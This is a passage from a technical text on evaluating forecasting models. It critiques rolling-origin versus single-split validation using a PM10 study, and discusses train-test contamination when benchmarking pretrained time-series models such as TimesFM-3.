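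The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a difference of 0.026 in MASE is weak. Two of the 11 collections, Weather and the quarterly tourism series, account for all of it. On the other nine, the mean MASE is 0.801 for validation across time and 0.802 for the best alternative. Weather has 21 series, of which 14 were available for tuning. The MASE also used one divisor per collection, so a few hidden series with large values may have determined the Weather result. Average ranks don't depend on the size of the gaps, and they support the finding more evenly. Validation across time had an average rank of 4.9 out of seven, and the alternatives were between 3.5 and 4.3.

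The three repetitions with different random seeds add less evidence than they seem to. For validation across time, two of the seeds gave identical results on 10 of the 11 collections. With the third seed, validation across time had a mean MASE of 0.862, in the middle of the range for the six alternatives (0.848 to 0.874), but its average rank was still the worst.

The study's design limits what a forecaster tuning λ can learn from it. Every procedure used validation across time to set each network's hyperparameters, so the study compares the procedures only for choosing among the ten architectures. Validation across time also used only one test period per series, so the study does not show how several rolling origins would have performed.

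### When one test year and 47 monthly tests disagree

In the studies above, the schemes with several test periods led to similar choices, while a single test period was less reliable. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) gives a detailed example, using forecasts of the daily concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) one to seven days ahead at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain.

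They compared two models, XGBoost and SARIMA, with persistence, which forecasts that every coming day will be like the latest one. XGBoost is a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. SARIMA is an autoregression with moving-average and seasonal terms, here with a weekly season. The measure is skill, one minus the ratio of the model's error to the error of persistence. A skill of 0.2 means the model's error is 20% smaller than that of persistence, and a negative skill means it is larger.

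They first fitted XGBoost on the data for 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. Its skill was between 0.231 and 0.299 at all seven horizons. They then used an expanding window that started with 2017 to 2019 and grew by a month at a time through 2023, which gave 47 monthly tests. The table shows the mean skill over those months.

| Days ahead | XGBoost | SARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.192 | 0.027 |
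| 2 | about 0 | positive |
| 3 | −0.022 | positive |
| 4 | about 0 | positive |
| 5 | 0.067 to 0.137 | positive |
| 6 | 0.067 to 0.137 | 0.203 |
| 7 | 0.067 to 0.137 | 0.192 |

One day ahead, XGBoost was no better than persistence in 34 of the 47 months. SARIMA had higher skill than XGBoost at every horizon. A forecaster who saw only the 2023 test would have expected XGBoost to cut the error by about a quarter at every horizon.

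The study shows that XGBoost's lead over persistence vanished at short horizons and that SARIMA was the better model in the rolling test. The title claims that the ranking reversed, but the study reports no skill score for SARIMA on the single split, so it does not show that XGBoost was ahead there.

The two tests also differ in the years they cover and the amount of training data, and both could have contributed to the results alongside the number of origins. The year 2023 may have been an easy one for XGBoost. Coverage at the station was poor before 2020, so the first rolling fit had at most about 670 days of data, compared with 1,645 for the single split. A short history hurts a flexible model more than a SARIMA model with a handful of coefficients. The early origins therefore put XGBoost at a disadvantage, and the later months are a better guide to how it would perform today.

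Averaging monthly skills can also give a different result from pooling the errors over the whole period, as the single split did for a full year. Suppose a model has an error of 6 in each of two months, and persistence has errors of 4 and 12. The monthly skills are −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of zero. Pooling the two months gives persistence a root mean squared error of 8.9 and the model a skill of 0.33. Elche has occasional spikes of Saharan dust, and persistence does badly after each one, so the mean of monthly skills could be well below the skill for the whole period.

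The pseudocode in the appendix gives the models data up to day t−1 but bases persistence on day t. If the program did the same, persistence had one more day of data than the models, which would matter most at the shortest horizon, where both models did worst. The comparison between XGBoost and SARIMA would still be fair, since both would have lacked that day.

### Pretrained models that may have seen the test data

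Rolling-origin errors have no cross-term because each forecast depends only on observations up to its origin. Pretrained forecasting models break this condition because their forecasts also depend on the weights of a neural network. Developers train the network once on a huge collection of series, and forecasters then apply it to a new series without fitting anything. If the training collection included the observation to be forecast, the weights may contain information about its error, even with a rolling origin.

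Ebrahim and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with 330 million parameters that Google released in August 2026. In one test they forecast 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition 18 months ahead, from up to three origins 12 months apart. The mean MASE was 0.914 for TimesFM-3, 0.923 for automatic ARIMA, and 0.907 for an average of three classical methods. These differences were not significant.

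They could not rule out that TimesFM-3 had an unfair advantage. Its developers excluded M4's monthly series from the documented part of the training data, but they excluded datasets by name, so a copy of an M4 series in another collection could have remained. They did not document the synthetic part of the training data.

A rolling origin can make evaluation worse for Chronos, another family of pretrained models. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, its developers trained the original models on M4's monthly series but held out the last 18 months of each, so a test on those months is clean. With a second origin 12 months before the first, 12 of the 18 target months would be in the training data. With a third origin 24 months before the first, all 18 would be. Adding these origins to make the score more reliable would contaminate it with errors on training data.

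Overlap between training and test data is common and hard to detect. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, in which only about 6% had never been in any model's training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than 50%. It also reports that an hourly traffic dataset appears to have been in both the training data and the published evaluation of the first TimesFM model.

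Contamination affects the choice of model as well as the error estimate. It helps the pretrained model but not a ridge regression that the forecaster fits at each origin, so its effect belongs to u, the part of the miss specific to one candidate. Rolling-origin scores would then favour the pretrained model even if it forecast the real future less accurately.

One safeguard is to test on series that did not exist when the developers trained the model. Ebrahim and colleagues did this by simulating 7,200 series from nine known processes at four lengths. TimesFM-3 had the lowest mean MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and a classical method did in the other 20. The training data may still include series similar to the simulated ones, because the developers trained TimesFM-3 partly on synthetic series.

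The other safeguard is to wait for new data. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented training data end in November 2023. The mean MASE was 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, 0.556 for the classical average and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 was slightly ahead of ARIMA on M4 and behind it on the new data. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak. The two sets of series are very different, the gap on the new data was not significant, and a few series on which TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far raised its mean. The median MASEs were close, 0.411 for ARIMA and 0.426 for TimesFM-3.

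New data accumulate slowly. A monthly series that runs to November 2026 has 36 observations after November 2023. With normally distributed errors, the average of 36 squared one-step errors has a standard error of about 24%, which is too large to tell two good models apart on a single series. Comparing models over many series helps, but less than the number of series suggests, because the series cover the same 36 months and share the same shocks.

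Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, propose a way to detect contamination by testing the model itself. They train the model a little further on a dataset and record how quickly its error falls and how far its weights move. If the model has seen the data before, its error tends to fall faster and its weights to move less. They tested the method on six pretrained models and 187 datasets, using documented training sources to determine which datasets each model had seen.

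A forecaster who cannot retrain the network can compare its lead over a simple autoregression before and after its training data end. Both models face the same shocks in each period, so a harder period alone should not remove the network's lead. If the lead largely disappears after the training data end, contamination is a likely reason, although a change in the series that hurts the network more than the autoregression could have the same effect.
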